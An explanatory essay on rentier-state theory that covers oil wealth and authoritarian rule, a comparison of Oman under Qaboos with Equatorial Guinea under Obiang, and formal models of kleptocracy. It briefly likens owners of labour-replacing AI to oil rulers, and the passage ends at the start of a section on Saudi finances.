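# Rentier states that distribute wealth while withholding political power

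## What a rentier state is and what the theory predicts

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents that foreigners pay and little from taxing its own people. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the standard examples. Their citizens typically get free schooling and health care, cheap fuel and a fair chance of a secure government job, but have little control over who governs them. Political scientists have argued for half a century about how much oil money contributes to this lack of control.

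The general question is whether a ruler can be generous with money while refusing to share power, and whether such generosity lasts. Voice, a narrower term than power, means an enforceable say in government through votes, a parliament with real powers, or courts that can overrule the ruler. A council that the king appoints and can dissolve at will does not count. The rentier bargain is the supposed exchange in which citizens receive benefits and low taxes and accept having no voice. Citizens never formally agreed to this exchange, and much of the dispute is about whether they accepted it at all.

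Writers on AI discuss rentier states because oil rulers are the closest precedent for people in power who do not need their population's work. Someone with sole control of a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) could draw income from machines much as a sheikh draws it from oil wells. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse" is the claim that owners of labour-replacing AI lose their incentive to invest in people. It is named after the resource curse, the older claim that resource wealth tends to worsen growth, government or democracy.

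### Rent, and who counts as a rentier

Rent is income from owning a scarce resource rather than from producing something. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $10 to get out of the ground, counting wages, equipment and a normal return on the capital. The other $60 is rent. A state with a million citizens that exports a million barrels a day on those terms collects about $22,000 per citizen per year before anyone pays tax. If the price then drops to $40, a fall of 43 percent, the rent halves. Rents can therefore be very large relative to a small population, and they rise and fall by a larger percentage than the price does.

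Every economy contains some rent, so the label needs a threshold. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, set four conditions. Rent has to predominate in the economy, which he admitted is a matter of judgment. It has to come from abroad, because domestic rent requires a productive economy to pay it, whereas foreign rent can sustain a country with hardly any domestic industry. Only a few people can be involved in generating it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. The government has to be its main recipient. Beblawi's figures for the Arab oil states show that oil provided more than 90 percent of budget revenue and 95 percent or more of exports, while no more than 2 or 3 percent of the labour force worked in producing and distributing it.

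The condition that only a few people generate the rent excludes some countries that live off natural assets. A country that earns its income from foreigners visiting its beaches, for example, is not a rentier state if most of its people work in tourism. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, pointed out that the definition includes many exporters of minerals other than oil but excludes exporters of crops. Farming needs many workers and generally yields no rent, and the export money mostly goes to private growers first, not to the government.

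### From Mahdavy to Beblawi and Luciani

The term "rentier state" is older than the theory. Economists in the early twentieth century used it for European countries that lent money to foreign governments, and Lenin used it as a term of abuse. Ross credits the present meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, who in a 1970 chapter on Iran applied the term to states that receive substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Mahdavy was writing about economic development, but the political side of the idea became hard to ignore after the oil price rises of the 1970s made several small monarchies very rich within a few years.

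In 1987, Beblawi, an economist who later became Egypt's prime minister, and the political economist Giacomo Luciani published *The Rentier State*, the book that gave the theory its standard form. Luciani distinguished production states, which rely on taxing what their people produce, from allocation states, which distribute income from abroad.

Beblawi's chapter describes how Gulf governments allocated wealth in practice. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, wanted the notable families to have a stake in the new state, so his government bought their land at prices that bore little relation to market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates copied the scheme within a decade or two. Governments also hired nearly any citizen who wanted a job. Foreign companies had to sell through local agents, and a citizen could act as a *kafil*, a sponsor who lends his name to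 a foreigner's trade or profession and takes a share of the proceeds. (Kafala, the sponsorship system that ties a foreign worker's legal residence to an employer, comes from the same word.) When Kuwait allotted each citizen shares in new companies, people who did not want theirs sold the right to them, which led to a brisk trade in citizenship certificates. The foreigners who did much of the productive work remained outside the political community.

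Beblawi thought that all this bred a "rentier mentality", in which people stop connecting reward with work. This is the weakest part of his account. Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, explains more convincingly why Saudi investors preferred trade to industry. They lacked reliable data, had no recourse when someone stole a proposal, and could not be sure of keeping control of what they built. People with an ordinary work ethic would make the same choice under those conditions.

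### How oil money might keep a ruler unaccountable

The case studies that followed contain several different causal stories, and their writers often ran them together. Ross pulled them apart.

The theory's best-known argument is that a government with enough oil revenue does not need to tax. Citizens who pay no tax do not regard the budget as their money, so they press less for a say in how officials spend it. The argument draws on early modern England and France, where, on a common reading, demands for representation arose when monarchs tried to raise taxes. Okruhlik notes that this reverses the old slogan to "no representation without taxation". The evidence Ross collects includes Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants, and Laurie Brand's study of Jordan, where a drop in foreign aid and in money from workers abroad led to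 greater pressure for representation in the 1980s.

John Waterbury found little evidence that taxpayers in the Middle East, in the twentieth century or earlier, had demanded that governments account for the taxes they collected. Harsh taxation produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. This is a serious objection to the claim that being taxed leads people to demand representation, but a weaker one to the claim that rulers give influence to people whose money they need. The Gulf merchants had influence while rulers depended on their money and lost it when that dependence ended, regardless of what anyone believed about taxation and representation.

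Another explanation is that oil revenue funds co-optation, which means winning people's compliance with benefits or posts rather than force. Every authoritarian government does some of this, but oil gives a ruler far more to spend on it, and the ruler doesn't have to take the money from people who would resent the loss. Ross cites studies that find this pattern in Saudi Arabia and Libya, and in Mexico, where the oil boom of the 1970s helped sustain one-party rule.

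Oil money can also stop independent groups from forming. Barrington Moore argued that democracy in England and France owed much to a business class that did not live off the state, and Robert Putnam argued that democracy works better where people have many civic associations. Both the business class and the associations have little room to grow if the state is everyone's customer, employer and patron. Scholars disagree about whether rulers intended this. Ruth First saw no consistent policy in Libya against an independent business class, only state ventures that crowded it out. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments of the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and set up compliant ones, using spending programmes designed to depoliticise the population. On Chaudhry's account, the welfare state and the control of politics were a single project.

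Rulers can also use oil revenue for repression, which needs no bargain with citizens. Citizens of oil states may want democracy as much as anyone else does, but their rulers can afford more soldiers and police. In the Republic of Congo, the government used the oil revenues of the 1990s to build up its army and train a special presidential guard. Mineral wealth can also lead to a larger army if the deposits lie under the land of an ethnic or religious minority and people begin to fight over them. Military spending does not guarantee that a ruler stays in power, however. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military, and a revolution removed him in 1979.

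The last mechanism works through society rather than the state. According to modernisation theory, growth leads to democracy because people get more schooling, which makes it easier to organise, and move into specialised jobs, where they get used to thinking for themselves and become hard to replace. Oil can make a country rich without those changes. Ronald Inglehart, whose version Ross follows, remarked that if wealth alone were enough, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. The argument about jobs fits the Gulf better than the one about schooling, since governments there provide a good deal of education, but citizens tend to work in government offices while foreigners do much of the rest.

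Ross says that all of these mechanisms may operate at once, and his regressions on 113 countries, which link oil wealth to less democracy, lend some support to several of them. They are hard to separate in any one country because each would produce a quiet public, but they differ in what would end the quiet. If spending explains it, cuts to benefits should lead to protests. If low taxes explain it, new taxes should do the same. If repression explains it, citizens may have been unhappy throughout, and their discontent will become visible only when the police falter.

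### Generosity or neglect

The theory described so far assumes that the ruler will spend on the population. Another group of scholars, who build formal models of how rulers stay in power, predicts the opposite. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares the two predictions and describes the conflict between them as unresolved.

In these models, an ordinary ruler gains from healthy and educated subjects because they produce more, and he can tax what they produce. A ruler who lives on foreign rent hardly needs the extra growth, so he gets little return from spending on clinics and schools. That spending may also endanger him, since people with more education and resources are better placed to challenge him. A ruler does have to satisfy his winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power. If that is a small circle of relatives and officers, he pays them well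 and lets everyone else go without. This is called kleptocracy, rule for the enrichment of the rulers.

Rentier-state theorists argue, in effect, that broad benefits keep the population docile and that oil makes them affordable. They have some support on schooling, since Eibl and Hertog cite recent work showing that governments can use it to instil compliance. But Eibl and Hertog also fairly object that rentier theory never explains why a ruler would gain from buying off people who may be unable to hurt him. Spending on the population protects the ruler only if it could otherwise threaten him, and the two camps make different assumptions about whether it can. Eibl and Hertog argue that the answer depends on whether the ruler faces a centre-seeking threat, an organised movement that aims to take over the national government. They use this to explain why Oman's ruler spent widely while Equatorial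 Guinea's, with similar resource income per head, did not.

The two camps agree on political voice, which neither expects an oil ruler to grant if he can avoid it. In *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, Ziad Daoud of Harvard's Belfer Center explains that governments in the region look for new rents instead of sharing decisions because "it's easier to give up money than power."

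### Does the money buy quiet?

Okruhlik thinks the theory leaves out politics. She observes that rulers choose who gets the money, and that in Saudi Arabia their choices created the opposition the money was supposed to prevent.

Some of her examples concern people the ruling family tried to favour. It filled the bureaucracy with people from Najd, the central region where its support was strongest, and used contracts to create a Najdi business class. When oil revenue fell in the 1980s and the family tried to restructure the economy, the officials and businessmen, who were often kin, resisted together. The government also kept funding religious universities while it halted other projects, hoping to gain some legitimacy from them. By the early 1990s a quarter of all university students attended religious institutions. These institutions, with computers, fax machines and libraries that the state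 had paid for, became the nucleus of early opposition.

Other groups in Saudi Arabia lost out. The government moved embassies and bank headquarters to Riyadh from the Hejaz, the old commercial region in the west, and routed pilgrims away from Jeddah's markets. The Hejazi merchants responded by banding together. The Shia of the Eastern Province worked in the oil economy but had few schools or hospitals, and development money reached them only after they rioted in 1979 and 1980. In the southwest, which also waited a long time for its share, Okruhlik found a lack of support for the state more than active opposition.

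This is strong evidence against the idea that oil wealth makes a population content, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it helps a ruler keep power. After the Gulf War of 1991, when businessmen and then 453 religious scholars, judges and professors had petitioned King Fahd for reform, his government arrested critics and cancelled two years of mortgage payments, at a cost of more than $1 billion. In 1992 he announced a consultative council of sixty members, all appointed by him, whose advice would not be binding. The petitioners had mostly wanted fairer distribution, accountability and the rule of law, but they got some money and no say in government. Okruhlik grants that wealth gives a state more strategies, but argues that someone still has to choose among them and can choose badly.

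In 2011 the political scientist Matthew Gray amended the theory in a different direction, proposing the term "late rentierism" for what the Gulf monarchies had become. They still depend on rent and withhold political power, but their rulers monitor public opinion, seek foreign business and build ambitious state companies. The amendment drops the caricature of a government that only hands out cash. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because attentive and inattentive rulers now both count as rentiers.

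### Oil, or what came before it?

Some critics doubt that oil was the cause. *Reassessing Rentier State Theory*, a doctoral-style critique from Newcastle University, is an example of this criticism.

*Reassessing Rentier State Theory* (2024) argues that rentier theory is Eurocentric because it assumes an intrinsic link between oil and authoritarian rule, and so overlooks the tribal systems that shaped Gulf politics before modern states existed. The paper also criticizes the theory for assuming that a country cannot prosper and diversify its economy without becoming democratic.

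These criticisms have some merit. The argument about taxation does come from English and French history, and Waterbury objects that it applies poorly elsewhere. Beblawi did consider the tribes, writing that a long tribal tradition of buying loyalty magnified the effect of oil. But tribal heritage alone cannot explain the change Crystal describes in Kuwait and Qatar, where rulers answered to the merchants less after the discovery of oil, though the heritage stayed much the same. The complaint about prosperity is still disputed, since Daoud does maintain that economic reforms in the region are unlikely to succeed without political opening.

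### Is the Gulf "post-rentier"?

The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla argues that the argument is out of date because the Gulf monarchies are now largely "post-oil and post-rentier". He says that oil matters less to their economies than it did, that they have begun to tax, and that they own four of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

Daoud answers each claim. On oil, he uses International Monetary Fund estimates of the price per barrel at which a country's exports cover its imports and the money that foreign workers send home. The Gulf average, weighted by the size of each economy, rose from $47 in 2016 to $64 in 2024, although the price fell in Qatar, Oman and Bahrain. If the figures are in current dollars, as such estimates normally are, US inflation of about 30 percent over those years accounts for most of the rise. The estimates offer little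 evidence that the Gulf is either escaping its dependence on oil or deepening it.

His reply on taxes is better. Several Gulf states have introduced a value-added tax, and the United Arab Emirates introduced a 9 percent corporate tax in 2023, but taxes in the Gulf still raise less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies and more than 15 percent in emerging markets. Rulers have also been careful about whom they appear to tax. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, presented the new taxes as a way to recover money from foreigners and spend it on citizens, which is nearly the opposite of asking citizens to pay for their government.

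The crown prince said in 2016 that he wanted investments to become the source of the government's revenue. A fund that holds foreign assets, employs few people and pays its returns to the state meets Beblawi's conditions about as well as an oil field does, so a country can replace its oil revenue with such returns and still depend on rent.

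## Oman and Equatorial Guinea: why one ruler shared oil money and another kept it

A ruler who receives oil rents has no obvious reason to share them. The ruler of Oman, in the south-east of the Arabian Peninsula, shared them, while the ruler of Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish colony in Central Africa, kept them. Eibl and Hertog compare the two countries because their resource rents were almost equal, at a little over $8,000 per head a year between 1995 and 2014, and because a single autocrat governed each for decades. Sultan Qaboos bin Said ruled Oman from 1970 until he died in January 2020. Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979 and was still president in 2025. Qaboos overthrew his father and Obiang overthrew his uncle, and neither gave the public a real say in who should govern.

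### How far apart the two countries are

Comparisons of the two countries usually rely on death rates among young children. Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The two labels appear to be swapped. The World Bank series in FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* puts infant mortality (deaths before the first birthday) at 156.9 in 1971 and 9.5 in 2010, so the Omani figures are almost certainly infant rates. UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea* gives an under-five rate of 109.4 in 2010, which matches the figure Eibl and Hertog label as infant mortality. Under-five rates are always higher than infant rates, so comparing one country's infant rate with the other's under-five rate exaggerates the gap.

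The gap is still very large when the measures match. Oman's 1971 rate in the table comes from IndexMundi's *Oman*, which reposts United Nations estimates, and its recent figures come from UNICEF's *Oman*. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality rate comes from FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea*.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Under-five deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 216 | 263 |
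| Under-five deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 12 | 109 |
| Under-five deaths per 1,000 births, 2024 | 10 | 68 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9.5 | 75 |
| Infants with third dose of diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccine, latest | 99% | 78% |
| Children with second dose of measles vaccine, latest | 99% | 53% |
| People with at least basic drinking water, latest | 93% | 65% |

Some of Oman's success reflected a regional trend. According to the World Bank, child mortality across the Middle East and North Africa fell by 87 percent between 1970 and 2010, from 206 to 27 deaths per thousand births. The same percentage drop would have taken Oman's under-five rate from 229 to about 30, but it fell to 12. Oman's infant mortality was also falling well before Qaboos took over, by about 7 deaths per thousand births a year in the 1960s, although estimates for a country with so few hospitals must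 be rough.

Comparing the two countries from 1971 to 2010 also favors Oman, which began exporting oil in 1967. Large-scale production in Equatorial Guinea started only in the mid-1990s, so Obiang's country had no oil money for most of that period. A fairer comparison starts when each country's oil income began. Infant mortality fell by 62 percent in Oman in the fifteen years after 1967, but by 35 percent in Equatorial Guinea in the fifteen years after 1995, even though vaccines and treatments had improved in the meantime. This gap is smaller than the one in the original comparison, but it still needs explaining.

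### Oman from 1965 to 1976

Qaboos's father, Sultan Said bin Taimur, ruled one of the poorest countries in the region. Anglim (2023), in *Securing Oman for Development*, counts two small hospitals for a million people in 1970. Said was determined to stay out of debt, and he stalled most of the few health and education projects he had started, which exasperated his British advisers. Oman was then under British protection, and British diplomats kept unusually detailed notes of their talks with the sultan and his circle. Eibl and Hertog use these notes to reconstruct what the people around the sultan wanted and feared.

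In the 1968 budget, with oil revenue already growing, defence took 75 percent of spending, health 1.3 percent and education 0.8 percent. Said's reasons were political as well as temperamental. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." But his interior minister told the British in 1968 that the country needed much faster development, and Qaboos complained in private that his father was cut off from the people.

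The revolt that eventually led to Said's overthrow began in 1965 as a local insurgency in the southern region of Dhofar. In 1968 the rebels reorganised as the Popular Front for the Liberation of the Occupied Arabian Gulf, an openly Marxist movement that aimed to overthrow the central government and take over all of Oman and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. Their main complaint was that Oman stayed poor while its oil revenue grew and living standards rose in neighbouring countries. Hunger and oppression motivated ordinary fighters more than Marxist doctrine did. In 1969 a second, more urban organisation, the National Democratic Front, began to recruit discontented young Omanis across the rest of the country.

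By the end of that year the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971, and regretted that the sultan would not provide the hospitals and schools that might have improved his standing with the young. In the first half of 1970 the rebels seemed to be winning in Dhofar. The National Democratic Front then attacked the armed forces in mainland Oman, which persuaded Qaboos and his British backers to act.

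*Muscat and Oman* (1970), a file of official correspondence in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive, covers British plans for a total communications blackout until the royal family had elected Qaboos, and for preventing anyone from handing him over to his father if the coup failed. Word had leaked by 6 July, when British television carried an item on rumours of a palace coup. On 23 July, soldiers from the Desert Regiment chased Sultan Said through his palace in Salalah. According to Marriott (2020), in *The Sultan, the Imam and the Question of Oman*, Said barricaded himself in a room and gave up after a threat to burn him to death with a phosphorus grenade. By then he had four bullet wounds. He signed his abdication and spent his last two years in exile, first at the Dorchester Hotel in London.

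Within days Qaboos ordered schools, health facilities and water distribution. The budget figures that Eibl and Hertog collected from British reports show how fast the change was:

- Total spending more than doubled, from 20.6 million rials to 46 million in 1971, and still came to only 92 percent of revenue. It rose by another 70 percent in 1972.
- Development projects, including schools and hospitals, took more than 40 percent of spending in 1972.
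- The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 at the end of the year.
- Between 1970 and 1973 the number of schools rose from 3 to 68, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29.

Oil prices soared between 1973 and 1975, so Qaboos could pay for both a bigger army and a welfare state. In 1975 the government spent more than 500 million rials, 45 percent of it on defence and security. The rest was more than three times the entire 1973 budget.

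The notes also record why he did it. In 1971 William Luce, a senior British official, reported after talking with Qaboos that the sultan fully understood how much stability depended on rapid development. Eibl and Hertog argue that diplomats had no reason to flatter him in confidential reports, and that they had complained freely about his father. Their argument is mostly persuasive, though diplomats who had helped install a ruler had some interest in telling London they had chosen well. The spending figures do not depend on anyone's account of his motives.

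The spending's role in ending the revolt is harder to judge. A British dispatch of 1970 already described the beginnings of civilian government as winning Dhofaris back and splitting the rebels. In 1975 the ambassador wrote of the sultan's generosity to those who changed sides. But the army was also growing, and Iran sent military help from late 1972. By 1976 the government had defeated the rebels in Dhofar and broken up the networks elsewhere. Iranian help cannot explain the welfare decisions, which came before it, but it may explain some of the victory.

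### Equatorial Guinea under Obiang

Obiang had been in power for about sixteen years when large-scale oil production began. Eibl and Hertog, drawing on a 2004 study by Geoffrey Wood, write that the president's small entourage monopolised the oil wealth and that hardly any state existed outside the security services. Obiang's son Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, usually called Teodorín, became vice-president.

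The son's purchases led to court cases in the United States and France. In 2014 he settled a civil case with the United States Department of Justice and agreed to give up a mansion in Malibu, a Ferrari and part of a collection of Michael Jackson memorabilia. The department alleged that he had amassed more than $300 million in assets on an official salary of less than $100,000 a year. Because he settled, no American court ruled on that allegation. A French court convicted him in 2017 of laundering the proceeds of embezzled public money. France's highest court rejected his last appeal in 2021, which left him with a suspended prison sentence of three years, a fine of €30 million and the loss of his French assets, including a mansion on the avenue Foch in Paris. Equatorial Guinea said the mansion was its embassy, but the International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2020, and in September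 2025 it declined to order France to delay selling the building.

Life for everyone else has improved slowly. WHO's *Equatorial Guinea* puts health spending at $234 per head in 2023, or 3.5 percent of GDP, and life expectancy in 2021 at 60 for men and 63 for women. Under-five mortality fell by 38 percent between 2010 and 2024, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that the ruler kept the oil money throughout the whole period. The 2024 rate was still nearly seven times Oman's.

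The threats Obiang has faced did not require him to win over the poor with services such as clinics. In 1998 armed men from a separatist movement on the island of Bioko attacked military posts, and in 2004 foreign mercenaries plotted to overthrow him. Neither group was a mass movement that could have taken over the national government by appealing to poor people across the country. This fits Eibl and Hertog's theory but supports it only weakly, because they use Equatorial Guinea only as an opening contrast and do not study its ruler's decisions as they do Oman's.

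### How a ruler can take the money and survive

Kleptocrats often stay in power for a long time. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Congo (then Zaire) for 32 years. In the 1970s he received 15 to 20 percent of the state's operating budget directly, and by one estimate his fortune had reached $5 billion by the early 1980s. He had no broad base of support. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) offers a formal explanation of how such a ruler stays in power.

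In one model of divide-and-rule, a ruler taxes two groups of producers and also receives rents and foreign aid. The groups can remove him only if they act together. If one group proposes this, the ruler can respond before the other replies, offering the second group a bribe to stay loyal and imposing a punishing tax on the first. If he can afford a large enough bribe, the second group accepts it. Knowing this, the first group never makes the proposal, and the ruler never has to pay the bribe. A ruler can therefore appear unopposed because his potential opponents expect to fail.

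For example, if each group would be 10 units better off without the ruler, he can outbid that gain with 15 units of oil money in reserve but not with 5. More rent therefore makes kleptocracy safer, but Acemoglu and colleagues point out one exception. Whoever removes the ruler may get a share of the oil, so more oil money makes rebellion more attractive if the groups are patient enough. The model also implies that a powerful group of producers can restrain a ruler because it has more to gain from democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this is one reason Botswana, with its politically strong cattle owners, avoided the worst policies.

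Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, start from the size of the winning coalition. A ruler can reward his supporters with private goods, such as cash and posts, which only they receive, or with public goods, which benefit everyone. His budget has to satisfy

R + N·t·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is the ruler's income. R is revenue that needs no work from citizens, such as oil rent or aid. The rest is tax from N residents at rate t, and their output, f(g), rises with the amount of public goods, g. The right side is his spending on public goods at price p and on private goods worth z for each of the W members of his coalition. He can use any surplus as he likes.

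A ruler can cheaply give private rewards to a coalition of 50 generals and cousins. Giving equal rewards to half a million people would be ruinously expensive, so a ruler who needs that many supporters does better to build hospitals that everyone can use. Oil gives rulers more reason to keep the coalition small, because producing it takes few workers. A small coalition is also loyal, because a challenger who wins with a defector's help may later replace him with someone else he prefers. The defector's chance of a permanent place is W/S, where W is the number of places in the coalition and S is the number of people eligible for one. With 200 places and 100,000 candidates, that is 0.2 percent.

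The model also covers revolution. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make it easier for people to organise against the government. A threatened ruler can therefore either provide more, so that people have less reason to revolt, or provide less, so that they are less able to. In a simulation by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, rulers are safe if their coalition is smaller than 39, because the public cannot organise, or larger than 662, because the public is fairly content. Between those sizes, revolt is a real danger, and the ruler cuts public goods if his coalition is smaller than about 494 and expands them if it is larger. Oil generally widens the range of coalition sizes in which he cuts them.

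Their data support this for governments with small coalitions. When signs of revolt were increasing, extra oil or aid income worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall in public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. In countries with large coalitions, the extra income made no difference. But their public goods index combines civil liberties, radios per person, general strikes and whether the government reports its tax revenue. It leaves out clinics and schools, and they say that public health does little to help people organise.

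This resolves much of the apparent conflict with the Omani case. An oil ruler who fears revolution can both restrict the press and build hospitals, because the restrictions make revolt harder and the hospitals make it less appealing. Eibl and Hertog find that physical repression rises after such movements appear, in oil states and elsewhere. The two camps still disagree about schools, which Qaboos built despite Said's fear of them.

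### When sharing pays the ruler

Eibl and Hertog accept the kleptocracy models' starting point, but expect an oil ruler to change course when he faces opponents who want to take over the central government, have mass support and could plausibly succeed. Quarrels within the elite do not have this effect, since he can settle them by paying a few people. Brief protests are unlikely to have a lasting effect. Separatists mostly want to rule themselves, so a new national health service is unlikely to satisfy them, and governments often punish their regions by withdrawing services.

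A made-up example shows how the threat of overthrow can make sharing the better choice for a selfish ruler. Suppose he has 100 units of rent and can either keep it all or give away 30. He cares only about how much he can expect to keep, and he gets nothing if he is overthrown. In quiet times the chance of overthrow is 2 percent whatever he does, so keeping everything is worth 98 to him and sharing is worth 68.6. Then a movement appears that raises the chance to 50 percent if he keeps everything but only 10 percent if he shares. Keeping everything is now worth 50 and sharing is worth 63, so he does better by sharing even though his motives haven't changed. If the risk under sharing stays at 10 percent, sharing is the better choice whenever the risk of keeping everything exceeds 37 percent.

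He could also use force. If repression costs 20 units and fails 15 percent of the time, it is worth 68 units to him, more than sharing. If it fails 30 percent of the time, it is worth only 56, and sharing is better. The two options are equal at a failure rate of about 21 percent, so his choice may depend on how much he trusts his officers.

A richer ruler can afford both sharing and repression. If he has 400 units, the two still cost 30 and 20, and doing both brings the risk of overthrow back down to 2 percent, the combination is worth 343, against 333 for sharing alone. For the ruler with 100 units, the combination is worth only 49. Eibl and Hertog think oil matters because rulers of poor countries may have to choose between soldiers and clinics, while Qaboos did not have to choose.

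The example assumes that a gift of 30 calms people, but in the model Cordella and Onder (2020) present in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict while transferring a small share can trigger it. They also find that only some of the transfers that would be best in advance are still worth making when payment is due. A threatened ruler may promise more than he will later want to hand over, and people who expect this have less reason to stop fighting.

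### A test across countries

One country cannot show whether the theory holds in general, and the other Gulf monarchies make a poor control group because they all faced similar movements at some point. Eibl and Hertog therefore used a worldwide dataset that starts in 1950. They counted a country as threatened once experts from Varieties of Democracy, a project that scores political institutions, judged that a movement against the system posed a substantial danger to the regime. They counted it as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per head in oil rents.

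To estimate the effect of a threat, the study needed to estimate how each country would have fared without one. It used the generalised synthetic control method, which estimates trends shared by many countries from those that faced no such threat. The study then measured how closely each threatened country had followed those trends before its movement appeared, and used this to project how the country would have fared afterwards. The estimated effect is the difference between the projection and what happened. The table gives the averages over the following fifteen years.

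| Country and threat | Secondary enrolment (percentage points) | Primary enrolment (percentage points) | Health equality (0 to 4) | Education equality (0 to 4) | Threatened countries in each estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich, centre-seeking | +15.0 | +9.7 | +0.25 | +0.22 | 7 to 16 |
| Oil-rich, separatist | no clear effect | −8.9 | no clear effect | +0.36 | 3 to 5 |
| Oil-poor, centre-seeking | no clear effect | −5.9 | no clear effect | −0.09 (weak) | 8 to 16 |
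| Oil-poor, separatist | −5.5 | +11.5 | no clear effect | −0.12 | 4 to 7 |

Only the top row improves on every measure, as the theory predicts. The large gain in secondary enrolment is the most informative result, because secondary schools are expensive and many countries, even poor ones, reached nearly full primary enrolment anyway. The gains in equality are modest, at a quarter of a point on scales that run from 0 (at least three-quarters of people lack good basic care or schooling) to 4 (fewer than 5 percent do).

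Other cells do not fit the theory well. Education equality rose most in oil states that faced separatists, where the theory implies that rulers have little reason to spend. Primary enrolment rose most in poor states that faced separatists, where the theory predicts harm. Each of these results rests on five countries or fewer, and Eibl and Hertog have reasonable doubts about the primary school data. But the sample behind the top row is small too, since its secondary school figure comes from nine countries.

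They checked the findings with another method, which treats oil income as a matter of degree and compares changes in threatened countries with changes elsewhere. It supports the pattern for everything except primary enrolment, but the estimated sizes differ. At Oman's level of rent, it implies gains of about 8 points in secondary enrolment, roughly half the original estimate, and 0.7 to 0.8 on the equality scales, about three times the original. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. The effect also held when they left out the Middle East, and when they kept only the first country in each region to face a given kind of threat, in case later rulers were copying their neighbours.

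Threats do not occur at random, and bad public services may provoke them. Eibl and Hertog reply that threatened countries had been following the same trends as their comparison groups before the threats emerged, and that if services had been getting worse, any later improvement would first have had to overcome that decline. This is a fair defence, but it cannot rule out the effects of everything else that changes when a country is close to revolution.

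A bigger gap is that they did not test the kleptocratic half of the argument, that unthreatened oil rulers provide less than rulers without oil. They compared threatened oil states with what those states would have looked like without the threat, so their statistics do not establish this claim, although Equatorial Guinea illustrates it.

### Other explanations

A movement's ideology probably matters. When Eibl and Hertog separated leftist movements from religious and far-right ones, the main result held only for the leftists. This finding is tentative because the group of other movements was small and mixed, but it makes sense, since people who demand a share of the country's wealth are easier to satisfy with schools and clinics than people who want religious law. Ideology may also be part of Obiang's luck, because his oil arrived after the Cold War, when a Marxist rebellion would have struggled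 to find a foreign sponsor.

Foreign patronage is a more serious rival explanation in Oman's case. British officials wanted development, helped to remove the ruler who refused it and advised the one who agreed. Their connection with Qaboos was also older than the revolt. Power (2026), in *The Making of a Client?*, examines the British part in his education from the mid-1950s to the mid-1960s. The archives show that Qaboos himself asked for projects, especially after the protectorate ended in 1971, but it is hard to say whose idea they were when his patrons had helped to educate him. Patronage can also weaken a ruler's reason to share wealth, since a ruler backed by a foreign army has less need to please his own people. When Eibl and Hertog exclude regimes that relied on foreign backing from the global data, the effect of a threat remains. Oil states without such a patron also changed course,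 although Britain may have decided how Oman did.

Oman had about a million people in 1970, and Equatorial Guinea has fewer than two million today, so small population size cannot explain why one ruler shared oil money and the other kept it. A small population does make sharing cheaper, which helps to explain why Gulf rulers could afford to share so much.

A ruler might also share oil money because he needs taxes. Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens* describes a model in which oil income no longer covers the budget and citizens refuse to pay tax because they expect officials to steal it. Handing out some of the oil money as cash gives the government something to lose, since citizens can withhold future taxes if it steals. The model may suit a country whose oil is running out, but it does not fit Oman in 1970, where oil revenue was growing and Qaboos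 had no need to tax anyone.

Fear of leftist movements explains the start of Oman's welfare state better than its survival, since those movements had practically disappeared by the late 1970s and the services continued. Eibl and Hertog suggest that people come to depend on such programmes, so cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. On this view, the ruler keeps spending to avoid provoking new opposition. A ruler whom no opposition could ever threaten would not have this reason. Gulf governments' emergency spending during the protests of 2011 is consistent with this view.

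The remaining explanation is the ruler's character, which has little place in the theory. Said and Qaboos ruled the same country, faced the same rebels and had access to the same oil. Said understood the danger but, unlike Qaboos, concluded that schools would make it worse. A threat therefore leads to welfare only if the ruler believes that generosity will save him, or if people around him can replace him with someone who does. In Oman, this took a palace coup, which depended on British planning, soldiers who would turn on their sultan and an heir willing to replace him.

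## Saudi Arabia: how oil money is divided between citizens, the royal family and state funds

Saudi Arabia publishes enough financial data for a rough estimate of how much oil money its citizens end up with, whereas the Omani case explains only why a ruler might decide to share it. The state oil company, Aramco, publishes audited accounts because it sells shares and bonds to outside investors, and the finance ministry publishes quarterly budget figures. King Salman is the head of state, but his son Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince and prime minister, runs most of the government, and no elected body votes on the budget.

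### From Aramco to the treasury

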